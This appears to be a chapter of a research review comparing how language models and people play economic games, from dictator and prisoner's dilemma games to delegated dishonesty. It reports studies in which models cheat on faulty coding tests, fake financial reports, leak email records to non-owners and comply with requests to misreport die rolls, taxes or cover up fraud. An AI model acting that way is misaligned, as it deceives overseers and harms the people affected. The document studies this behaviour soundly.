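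If the rankings worked as incentives, models should have written better texts for outcomes they ranked highly. The judges preferred those texts 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman instead stressed the importance of performing well, the judges preferred the resulting texts 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore write better texts when instructed to, but didn't do so for outcomes they had said they preferred. Stakes still had some effect, since the models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something plainly harmful.

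Threats in a prompt have had mixed results. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 model versions on coding tasks where they could cheat to satisfy a faulty test. They cheated in 64.7% of runs without pressure and 61.4% under a threat of shutdown. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), researchers warned models managing a company's finances that they would be dismissed for unfair conduct. GLM-4.5 then stopped faking reports, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still faked all five and DeepSeek V3.1 faked four of five.

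Stakes in a prompt seem to affect what models choose more than how well they work. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a sure sum or a gamble with even odds of paying half or one and a half times a stated amount. They raised that amount from $10 to $10 million and looked for the certainty equivalent (CE), the sure sum that the model considers as good as the gamble. They express caution as

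(CE − EV)/EV

where EV is the gamble's average payoff. A score of zero is neutral, and a negative score means that the model gives up some money on average to avoid the risk. Claude Opus 5 went from about −5% at $10 to −15% at $10 million. At the top of the scale, it would therefore take a sure $8.5 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from −10% to −24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to −8%. Two smaller open models stayed close to neutral throughout.

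Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious as the stakes rose, with real money at stake. The models show the same pattern even though they have nothing to lose. They may have learned it from human text, or post-training may have taught them to be careful when a decision sounds important. Either way, the similar behavior isn't evidence that the models have the same motive as people.

Models sometimes react to changes in the stakes that shouldn't matter. In a prisoner's dilemma, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged, because whichever action had the smaller expected penalty still does. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested the effect of this scaling on five models, using ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by 8 percentage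 points across the ten scales, while Grok 4.20's ranged from 27% to 91%.

Stake size also affects human cooperation, though Han and colleagues note that the effects are usually modest. The models were probably not responding to the stakes themselves. The largest changes came at the smallest stakes, where the penalties were decimals such as 0.06, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of how it is written. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative.

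### Whose money is it?

Another problem with the dictator game is that the model's role differs from the person's. Suppose a woman receives $100 and gives $40 to a stranger. Most people would call that generous. If she instead hands the $100 to a model that buys things for her, and it gives $40 to a stranger, she would reasonably want her money back. If she had asked it to split the money evenly between two charities, giving one of them $40 would shortchange that charity. Giving away 40% can be generous, a breach of duty or a mistake, depending on whose money it is and what the owner wanted.

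Most dictator experiments with models don't specify any of this. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, told eight models to assume that they had $10 and to divide it between themselves and a participant. Most models usually split the money equally, and when they didn't, they tended to give away more than half. A model loses nothing by splitting the money equally, so this result doesn't show that the models are more generous than people, who give 28% on average.

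The models also responded to the amount differently from people. People tend to give a smaller share of larger sums, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a larger share. It was also far more generous when the researchers wrote the currency as "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". These are all older models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Research on what produces giving inside a model offers clearer evidence, though so far mainly for one small model. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave away 46.4% under a neutral prompt. Describing the model as generous raised this to 49.1%, and describing it as selfish lowered it to 22.1%, a drop larger than the gap between its usual gift and the human average.

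The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often have a recognizable meaning. They selected the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts. Some promoted words such as "split" and "equal", and others promoted "zero" and "minimal". To test whether the features caused the giving, the researchers kept the generous prompt but set some features to the values they had under the selfish one. Changing the features most active in step-by-step reasoning cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a random set of the same size. Changing features linked to emotional words had little effect.

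Pushing the model's activity in the generous or selfish direction also changed its behavior in other games. As the investor in a trust game, it normally sent 16.4% of its money, but it sent 43.2% when pushed in the generous direction and 2.8% when pushed in the selfish direction. Its answers to three reasoning puzzles barely changed. So the model's giving in the dictator game depends on something like a contrast between fairness and self-interest that it uses in several settings, and isn't just a memorized reply. But this mechanism doesn't require the model to give anything up, so "altruism" describes it only loosely.

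Some models are more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, and varied whether the model was choosing for itself, a person or another AI system. They measured each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it values as much as the gamble. Because the sure amounts were whole numbers of tokens, a risk-neutral model would score about 9.5, and lower scores mean more caution. Kimi K3 scored 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person. Claude Opus 5 scored 9.10 for itself, 7.98 for a person and 9.48 for another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.50 in all three cases. Since people tend to dislike risk, a good agent should arguably be more cautious on their behalf, and a test of Kimi K3 with only its own tokens would have missed that caution.

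Helping one person can mean failing another. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, disclosing 124 email records in the process. Each of these replies might have scored well on a test of helpfulness.

But being a good agent doesn't always mean getting the most money for the principal. Rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game costs the person the model represents money, yet Niszczota and Antoniou found that people considered rejection just as appropriate from a model as from a human player. A reputation for cooperating can also benefit the principal. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) analyze an AI agent that can only cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Selfish opponents who know this can safely exploit its user, but opponents who would cooperate with someone they trusted now have a reason to do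 so.

For a model that acts on someone's behalf, a better human baseline would come from people who also act for someone else.

### Comparing human and machine agents

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison by giving people and models the same role and instructions. It first tests how delegating affects people's honesty. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they could instead set a machine's goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". People's honesty thus depends heavily on their role, even when the money is the same.

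To study the agents, the researchers had 390 people write instructions for reporting ten die rolls. For each roll, the writer, or principal, earned the reported number in cents. Honest reports would have earned 35 cents, and ten sixes 60. The principals also stated which numbers they wanted the agent to report, and the researchers counted a wish for ten sixes as a request for full cheating.

Another 975 people then acted as agents, each handling four sets of instructions. For one set, chosen at random, they earned 5 cents for every report that matched the principal's wishes. The true rolls included only two sixes, so an agent who honestly answered a request for ten sixes would earn 10 cents from that set instead of 50.

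A second experiment used taxes. Principals earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Someone who earned E and declared R kept

E − 0.35R

so a person with $1.00 kept 65 cents after declaring everything and the full dollar after declaring nothing. This time 869 people acted as agents, with a bonus of up to $1 for declaring what the principal wanted.

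Across the two experiments, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

Principals might have worded their requests differently for machines, so the researchers also swapped the instructions. People received some that principals had written for machines, models received some meant for people, and neither knew which were which. The models still complied with requests for full cheating, and many people still refused. Nor were the human agents simply ignoring their instructions, because they nearly always followed requests for honesty. (A careless agent who copied down the true rolls would also have followed those requests, so this check isn't perfect.)

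Unlike the models, which had nothing to gain by complying, the people lost money if they refused. This difference strengthens the result, because pay, if it had any effect, made the people cheat more. Without it, the gap would probably have been wider.

Other motives may have worked in the opposite direction. Some human agents may have stayed honest because they worried about how the researchers would see them, which would widen the gap. Guilt would widen it too, but Köbis and colleagues suggest that machines comply more because they lack such moral deterrents. If the question is what happens when a company replaces a clerk with a model, the clerk's guilt is part of the answer. The bonuses were also small, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would refuse if refusing cost them a month's pay.

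### Warnings and newer models

The researchers also tested whether warnings would make the models more honest. They wrote a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a specific reminder that inaccurate reporting is dishonest, and a ban: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each one in the system prompt, where a company sets a model's general instructions, or at the end of the principal's request.

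In the die-roll task, any of the six combinations made GPT-4 refuse most requests for full cheating. The other three models mostly kept complying unless the ban came at the end of the request. In the tax task, all three warnings worked fairly well at the end of the request for every model except Llama. This is inconvenient for companies, which would rather write one general rule than a separate ban for every task.

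All four models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a direct retest on current ones. Indirect evidence suggests that compliance varies widely by model and by request. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive instructs an AI agent to help cover up fraud and violent crime. GPT-4.1 and GLM 4.7 complied in all ten runs, while GPT-5.2 always refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused consistently, although it had carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task. Whether a model will cheat over a few cents when told to is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will help with a serious crime.

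The coding results in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* show how quickly a figure can go out of date. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80% of its runs. Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in 1.7%, and the three Claude 5.5 models never did. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, cheated every time. No principal had asked for cheating in these tasks, so the results don't show how the same models would respond to a request for ten sixes. The 95% is therefore best read as a finding about four older models, and the experiment is worth repeating.

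### Which way the incentives push

Unequal incentives don't make every comparison useless. What matters is whether they push the gap in the direction of the finding or against it. Write the measured gap between model and people as

g = d + i

where d is the gap that would remain if both had the same incentives, and i is the part that comes from the difference in incentives. If i has the opposite sign from g, the incentives were hiding part of the difference, and d is larger than the measured gap. If i has the same sign as g, then d could be smaller, zero or even reversed.

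In the die-roll task, the models complied at least 55 percentage points more often than people. If paying the human agents affected their compliance, it raised it, which makes i negative. If only 30% of them would have complied without pay, the gap would have been 65 points.

In the dictator game, Llama 3.1 8B gave away 46.4% of the money and people give 28%, a gap of 18.4 points. Giving costs people money but costs the model nothing, and this difference probably explains some of the gap. If people gave 45% when dividing imaginary money, the gap would shrink to 1.4 points. The comparison therefore can't show that the model is more generous than people.

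The 45% is invented, but researchers can measure the real figure by giving people the same unpaid task as the model. Doing so removes only the difference in pay. An unpaid person may still care how the experimenter sees them, and the money in the task may still belong to someone else.

The rule can also give different answers for two models in the same game. Vlaev's experiment suggests that people expect to cooperate more when the stakes are imaginary than they do for real money. A model that cooperates more than paid participants may therefore differ from them only because its stakes are imaginary. That explanation doesn't work for a model such as GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated in Affonso's games, because imaginary stakes should have made cooperation easier.

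## Games in which ordinary human play can be exploited

Even with the same stakes and role, a model that plays a game as people do may play it badly, because an opponent who knows people's habits can exploit them. A model that copied human play would share these weaknesses, and removing them would make it look less human.

### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much an opponent who knows an agent's way of playing can gain at its expense. The definition is simplest for a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Write u(s, t) for the average payoff from playing strategy s against strategy t, and v for the value of the game, the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee against any opponent. The exploitability of s is then

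E(s) = v − min u(s, t)

where the minimum is over all the strategies t that an opponent could use.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. The value of the game is 0, because a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. Suppose another player picks rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half of the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock would break even and always playing scissors would lose, so the biased player's exploitability is 0.25.

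Random play is safe, but it only breaks even against the player who favors rock, whereas always playing paper would earn 0.25 points a round. However, exploiting a habit this way makes a player predictable too. An opponent who notices can answer with scissors every time, so always playing paper has an exploitability of 1.

People do have habits in this game. They favor rock on the first move, for instance, and often react to wins and losses in predictable ways. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, tested how well people and models find such habits in an opponent. They used existing data from 411 people and had four models play the same games, each lasting 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs. Some programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat the opponent's previous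 move. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's moves and played to beat the predicted next one. (A win paid 3 points and a loss cost 1, so the game was not strictly zero-sum, but random play is still the equilibrium.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the rule-following programs, apparently because they found the rules sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates. The open-weight gpt-oss-120B got worse as the game went on, and neither people nor models made progress against the most complex rule.

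To look for the reason, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to search for short programs that predicted each player's moves. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move, while the programs for the two Gemini models counted how often each move followed each other move. If an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, each move comes up a third of the time, so the next move can be predicted from which move follows which but not from the simple count. The program for people also learned from its own wins and losses, so it could still learn to beat the cycle, though probably more slowly. These programs are hypotheses that fit the data, and people or models may decide in some other way.

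None of the programs accounted for an opponent who was also studying the player, which is consistent with both people and models doing worse against such opponents. In a game like this, copying human habits only loses points, so there is little reason to want a model to match people unless it is standing in for them.

### When both players can gain

Exploitability needs more care in games where both players can gain. Take a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects), and an agent that cooperates with a fixed probability p. Against an opponent that always defects, the agent gets 0 when it cooperates and 1 when it doesn't, so it averages 1 − p. The defector averages 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. If the agent meets a copy of itself that chooses independently, each of them averages

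3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

The table applies these formulas to the human rate and to the lowest and highest rates in Affonso's study. Those two rates combine ten different games, so the table is only an illustration.

| Chance of cooperating | Agent's points against a constant defector | The defector's points | Points for each of two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
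| 37% (people) | 0.63 | 2.48 | 1.97 |
| 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.29 | 3.86 | 2.63 |

An agent does better against a constant defector the less it cooperates, and better against a copy of itself the more it cooperates, so the human cooperation rate of 37% is not the best choice against either opponent. It would be the best choice only against a particular mixture of opponents, about 69% constant defectors and 31% copies.

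Matching people therefore calls for a rate of 37%, resisting exploitation for 0%, and the best joint outcome for 100%.

The exploitability formula measures only how well an agent resists exploitation. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 point by always defecting. An agent that cooperates with probability p averages 1 − p points against a constant defector, so its exploitability is 1 − (1 − p) = p. The defector gains 4p compared with meeting another defector, whereas in a zero-sum game it would gain exactly what the agent loses. Always defecting has an exploitability of zero, but two copies of an agent that always defects get 1 point each when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

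A strategy that reacts to the opponent can avoid much of this conflict. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds against a constant defector, it earns 9 points, only 1 less than the 10 that constant defection guarantees. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, while two constant defectors earn 10 each. So it is often most useful to know when an agent cooperates, which its average cooperation rate doesn't show.

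### What the cooperation rates hide

Affonso's study is the broadest source on how models play such games. It covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, with 51,906 trials and nearly 827,000 decisions. The games include auctions, bargaining, trust games and coordination games, the last of which reward players for making compatible choices. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another, themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, five times per combination. The other nine models, which were larger, played only the fixed strategies, once each.

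The models differed much more in cooperation than in coordination or strategic depth. Their cooperation rates ran from 1.5% to 71.5%, their coordination scores from 0.62 to 0.85, and their scores for strategic depth, which come from games such as the beauty contest, from 0.54 to 0.90. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for depth. For cooperation, it was about 0.5, based on the 25 published rates. Affonso suggests that models learn similar strategic skills from similar training text, while each company's post-training shapes how much they cooperate. This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it didn't vary the training.

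Cooperation rates also changed a lot between versions. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3. A company that replaced one version with the next could therefore get a very different negotiator. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, and these rates may not carry over to them.

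The models differ more in the last round, because nobody can punish a defection there. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 54% in round nine to 0%. The human rate lies between the two, but it doesn't show which model behaved better. Against a tit-for-tat player, a model that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 points, 2 more than if it had cooperated throughout, and its partner earns 3 fewer.

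Affonso reads Claude Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation rate in the last round as a sign that the model treats cooperation as a goal in itself, but acknowledges that it may not reason backward from the end of the game. Its rate in round nine was 56%, so the last round seems to have made no difference.

The next table splits each model's choices by what the opponent did in the previous round.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
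|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 plays something close to tit-for-tat, so the earlier calculation greatly overstates how easy it is to exploit. If it cooperates only 4.5% of the time after a defection, a constant defector gets about 1.18 points a round from it after the first round, rather than the 3.86 calculated earlier. The same defector would get about 1.96 from Ministral 14B. Ministral 14B and DeepSeek R1, the two models with averages closest to the human 37%, cooperated after a defection more often than any of the other 23 models. Choosing a model for its human-like average would therefore have meant choosing one of the two that a constant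 defector could exploit most easily.

Llama 3.3 70B cooperated *more* after a defection than after cooperation, which rewards opponents for defecting. An average can't reveal that either.

A model's average cooperation rate also depends on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. Based on its own conditional rates, Haiku would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round if its opponents had cooperated 72% of the time, up from about 37%. Some of the difference between the two models' rates may therefore be due to their opponents, although a cooperative model also leads its opponents to cooperate more.

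People's cooperation is conditional too. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* uses 100-round games between people for comparison. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner, averaging 212 points, and 28.5% of the time when partners kept changing. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 300 when it and its partner both cooperated in every round. That is a better joint outcome than people managed, but the same policy would have scored zero against a partner that always defected.

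### Reasoning further than everyone else

In the beauty contest, where the number closest to two thirds of the average wins, playing better than people is not the same as playing closer to the equilibrium. If the other players average m and there are n players in all, the guess that exactly hits the target is

x = 2(n − 1)m/(3n − 2)

Against the human average of about 37, the best guess is about 25 in a large group but about 21 with three players, because one's own low guess pulls the average down. The equilibrium guess of 0 would win in a large group only if nobody else guessed below about 49. A model can therefore be more rational than people and still nearly always lose to them. (Two-player contests are an exception, since the lower guess always wins.)

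Economists often describe guesses by depth of reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the others and guesses 50 on average, and a player at each higher level assumes that everyone else is one level below:

guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

By this formula, the average human guess of 37 corresponds to a depth of about 0.7. The best guess against people is 25, which corresponds to a depth of about 1.7, one step deeper than the average.

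*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which models guessed around 18, which corresponds to about 2.5 steps of reasoning. In a large group of people averaging 37, a guess of 18 would miss the target by about 7, while a typical human guess would miss it by 12. The models would do better than most people even though they overestimate how far people reason, but they would lose that advantage if they reasoned much further.

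Teo's own experiments suggest that some models don't work out a depth of reasoning for the game they are playing. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models, an older open-weight family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Guesses in the beauty contest mostly fell as the models got larger, but the largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature. That number is 100 multiplied by two thirds twice, an early step in the textbook argument for a guess of 0. Each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers, while human guesses spread over several depths.

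The same models also changed little during a ten-round public goods game. People's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others had contributed on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, about as much as people do. It also gave more when the game had no fixed end, but telling it that the last round had come made almost no difference. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a fixed level of play that they associate with a type of game, and don't revise it as the game goes on.

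This description doesn't fit larger and newer models. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating only in the last round, and the stronger models in the rock-paper-scissors study learned their opponents' rules faster than people did. Other evidence on adaptation is weak. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) changed the opponent's strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their table shows the best model adjusting in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but their introduction says people adapted faster. The study also had only ten human participants.

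### Free-riding by reasoning models

If more reasoning moves a model toward equilibrium play, it may also lead the model to stop cooperating. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this by having seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. It then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute, and the experimenters multiplied the group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Members of the group with sanctions got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or use to reward and punish each other. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. In that group, each member earned 52 tokens a round under full cooperation and 40 if everyone free-rode.

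In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The human figure comes from the 2006 experiment that the study adapts. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

| Player | Average contribution | Free-riding | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
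| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, contributed less than the conventional models. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. That is correct if the other players' contributions are fixed, but the other players were copies of the same model and mostly reasoned the same way, so they all ended up poorer. Llama, whose copies contributed nearly everything, earned 7 more tokens per round than o1-mini.

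The study doesn't establish that reasoning itself causes free-riding. o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. Its earnings fell, perhaps because it also punished more often relative to rewarding, and each punishment destroys 4 tokens in total. Affonso's data allow a closer comparison because they include some models both with and without extended reasoning. Cooperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 was 39.3% with extended reasoning and 39.8% without, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 26.5% with and 28.5% without. The free-riding may therefore result from how OpenAI trained those particular models, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

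Llama's average contribution almost exactly matched the human one, but Llama relied mainly on rewards. People used about 1.7 punishments for every reward, while Llama used 0.06. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether cooperation that rests on rewards would be stable. Groups made up of copies of one cooperative model don't test this, because they contain hardly anyone to punish. A group that included a determined free-rider would be a better test, and Llama's average contribution is little help in predicting how it would do in one.

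### How people treat machines

People often treat machines less generously than they treat each other, so a model may need more protection from exploitation than a person in the same position. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 90 experiments with computer players. The survey found that people tend to act more selfishly when such players are present and often exploit them.

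*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each played a single trust game or prisoner's dilemma for money, with either a person or an AI agent. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player gets nothing. Americans cooperated significantly less with the AI agent than with a person, while people in Japan treated the two alike. Americans also felt bad about exploiting a person but not about exploiting an AI agent.

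Many of the Americans apparently expected the machine to cooperate and took advantage of it. Distrust probably doesn't explain the American result, because earlier work found that Americans expected about as much cooperation from machines as from people. Both samples predate ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed since.

This matters for a model that imitates human trust. Suppose 60% of people repay trust from another person, but only 35% repay it from a machine. In Karpus and colleagues' game, trusting earns 70 points if the partner repays it and nothing otherwise. A person who trusts would average 42 points, more than the safe 30, while a machine would average 24.5. The same choice would be sensible for the person and a mistake for the machine. (These rates are invented for the example.)

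Machines don't always make joint outcomes worse. Fernández Domingos and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group 40 units of money, of which they could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they all had a 90% chance of losing it. Eight of the 12 groups whose members played for themselves reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 groups whose members each picked a simple program to play for them. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance, but it also has a plausible explanation. A program sticks to its plan, so nobody can give in to temptation halfway through or stop contributing for fear that others will stop. If this explains the difference, a program that copied people's tendency to change their minds would lose the advantage.

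### Human data as a guide to one's partners

Human play is often the wrong thing for a model to imitate in these games, but still the right thing to study if the model's partners are people. Suppose a model proposes how to split $10 in the ultimatum game, and people accept $4 in 95% of cases and $1 in 30%. An offer of $1 earns the proposer $2.70 on average, and an offer of $4 earns $5.70. The model needs to predict how often people refuse low offers, but it doesn't need to refuse them itself. Published experiments can supply these rates, and so can base models, which predict people's moves in repeated games fairly well.

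The data have to describe the partners the model will play with. For a model that plays with Americans, figures on how Americans treat each other may be too optimistic. If the partners are other models, human data may not help at all, and intuition may not either. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player beauty contest for a £3 prize, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess fell from 29 to 23, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Some of this may be practice, since the games against people always came first. Most of those who guessed 0 said the models would reason their way to the equilibrium, while others expected the models to cooperate and share the prize.

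Both models, early versions now long out of date, had guessed 50. The students' mistake happened not to hurt them, because with only three players any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. In a group of five or more, a guess of 0 would have lost.

Relying on data about other players is also risky when they can adapt. Always playing paper gains 0.25 points a round on average against someone who plays rock half of the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors, but loses 1 point a round to someone who predicts this and plays scissors. If those are the only two possible opponents, always playing paper gains points on average only when the first is more than 80% likely. A best reply to human habits therefore suits a single game against a well-studied population. In a long game against an opponent who learns, random play gives up a small gain but can't lose points on average.

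A model that knows people's habits can also use those habits against them. Wang and colleagues warn that models that predict opponents well could outmaneuver people in negotiations. But a model can resist exploitation without exploiting people. Tit-for-tat, for example, never defects first, and it gives up only 1 point to a constant defector over ten rounds.

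## What people do and what they ought to do

In a game with known payoffs, a researcher can calculate how much lower a model's payoff would be if it copied people. Most questions people ask a model have no known payoffs. If a woman asks whether she was wrong to miss her sister's wedding, and the model is easier on her than most people would be, the difference alone doesn't show whose judgment is better. Deciding that requires a standard of good judgment, and researchers disagree about where to get one.

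### Describing, judging and helping

In a 1988 book, David Bell, Howard Raiffa and Amos Tversky distinguished three kinds of theory about decisions. A descriptive theory explains how people actually decide, and succeeds if it fits their behavior. A normative theory sets out how an ideally rational agent would decide, and succeeds if its principles can be defended against objections. A prescriptive theory advises real people, who have limited time and attention, and succeeds if it helps them decide better.

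A famous experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman from 1983 shows the difference. They described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. If T means that she is a teller and F that she is a feminist, then

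P(T) = P(T and F) + P(T and not F)

The last term can't be negative, so "T and F" can't be more probable than T. Someone might pay more for a ticket that wins if Linda is a feminist bank teller than for one that wins if she is a bank teller. That person would be overpaying, because the second ticket wins whenever the first does.

The 85% figure is descriptive, and the rule about probabilities is normative. The prescriptive problem is how to help people avoid the mistake, and a lecture on probability may not be the best way. When Klaus Fiedler asked people in 1988 how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, the error rate fell from about 90% to about 20%.

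### What a human "error" shows

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer doubts that most of those students made an error. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean something like "believable", and a listener may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, because the other option mentions feminism. He also argues that simple rules of thumb often work well in the situations people normally face.

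Keith Stanovich and Richard West answered by comparing students' scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Students who avoided the conjunction fallacy scored about 80 points higher than those who committed it. If choosing the feminist bank teller were the clever reading of an ambiguous question, we'd expect the students who chose it to score higher. On some other problems, students who gave the textbook answer did no better on the SAT, and Stanovich and West took this as a reason to doubt that answer.

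Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans objected in 2011 that using able students' answers as the standard for good reasoning derives an "ought" from an "is", because those answers are only facts about what some people do. They want psychologists to describe reasoning without judging it.

Their logical point seems right, but the argument about the tickets supports the conjunction rule directly, without the SAT scores. The scores help show whether the students understood the problem as the experimenters meant it. A company that has to choose a model can't decline to grade the candidates, as a psychologist could. Agreement among the most capable models calls for the same caution, because it is evidence for an answer but may also come from a shared flaw in their training.

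*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* takes a position close to Gigerenzer's and suggests keeping or removing a model's biases depending on how well they work in practice. This is sensible where someone can measure the results, but it helps less in the case of the missed wedding.

### Where the model can stand

Suppose the conjunction rule is the right standard, so the desired error rate is zero, and that people's error rate is 85%. The model rates below are invented.

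| Model's error rate | Gap from people | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0 points | Shares the human failing |
| 10% | −75 points | Has moved from people toward the norm |
| 100% | +15 points | Has moved away from both |

The best of these models differs from people by far the most. The model that matches people exactly has a serious fault that a comparison with people can't reveal.

A model can also overshoot the norm. If an equal split is right in a dictator game, a model that gives away 60% gives too much, but it is still closer to the norm than people, who give 28%.

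Sometimes there is no agreed norm to place on the scale. The spread of human answers is then informative in itself, because it shows how much reasonable people disagree. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, studied such cases using r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had a model reword the posts to make them harder to recognize, and ended up with 1,618 dilemmas and about 32 human judgments of each. They then asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. Their measure is

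Δ = |p − q|

where p is the share of people who found the behavior acceptable and q is the share of the model's answers that did. The best single models averaged 0.25. The models were close to people when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the GPT models were off by about 0.34, and they usually called the behavior acceptable.

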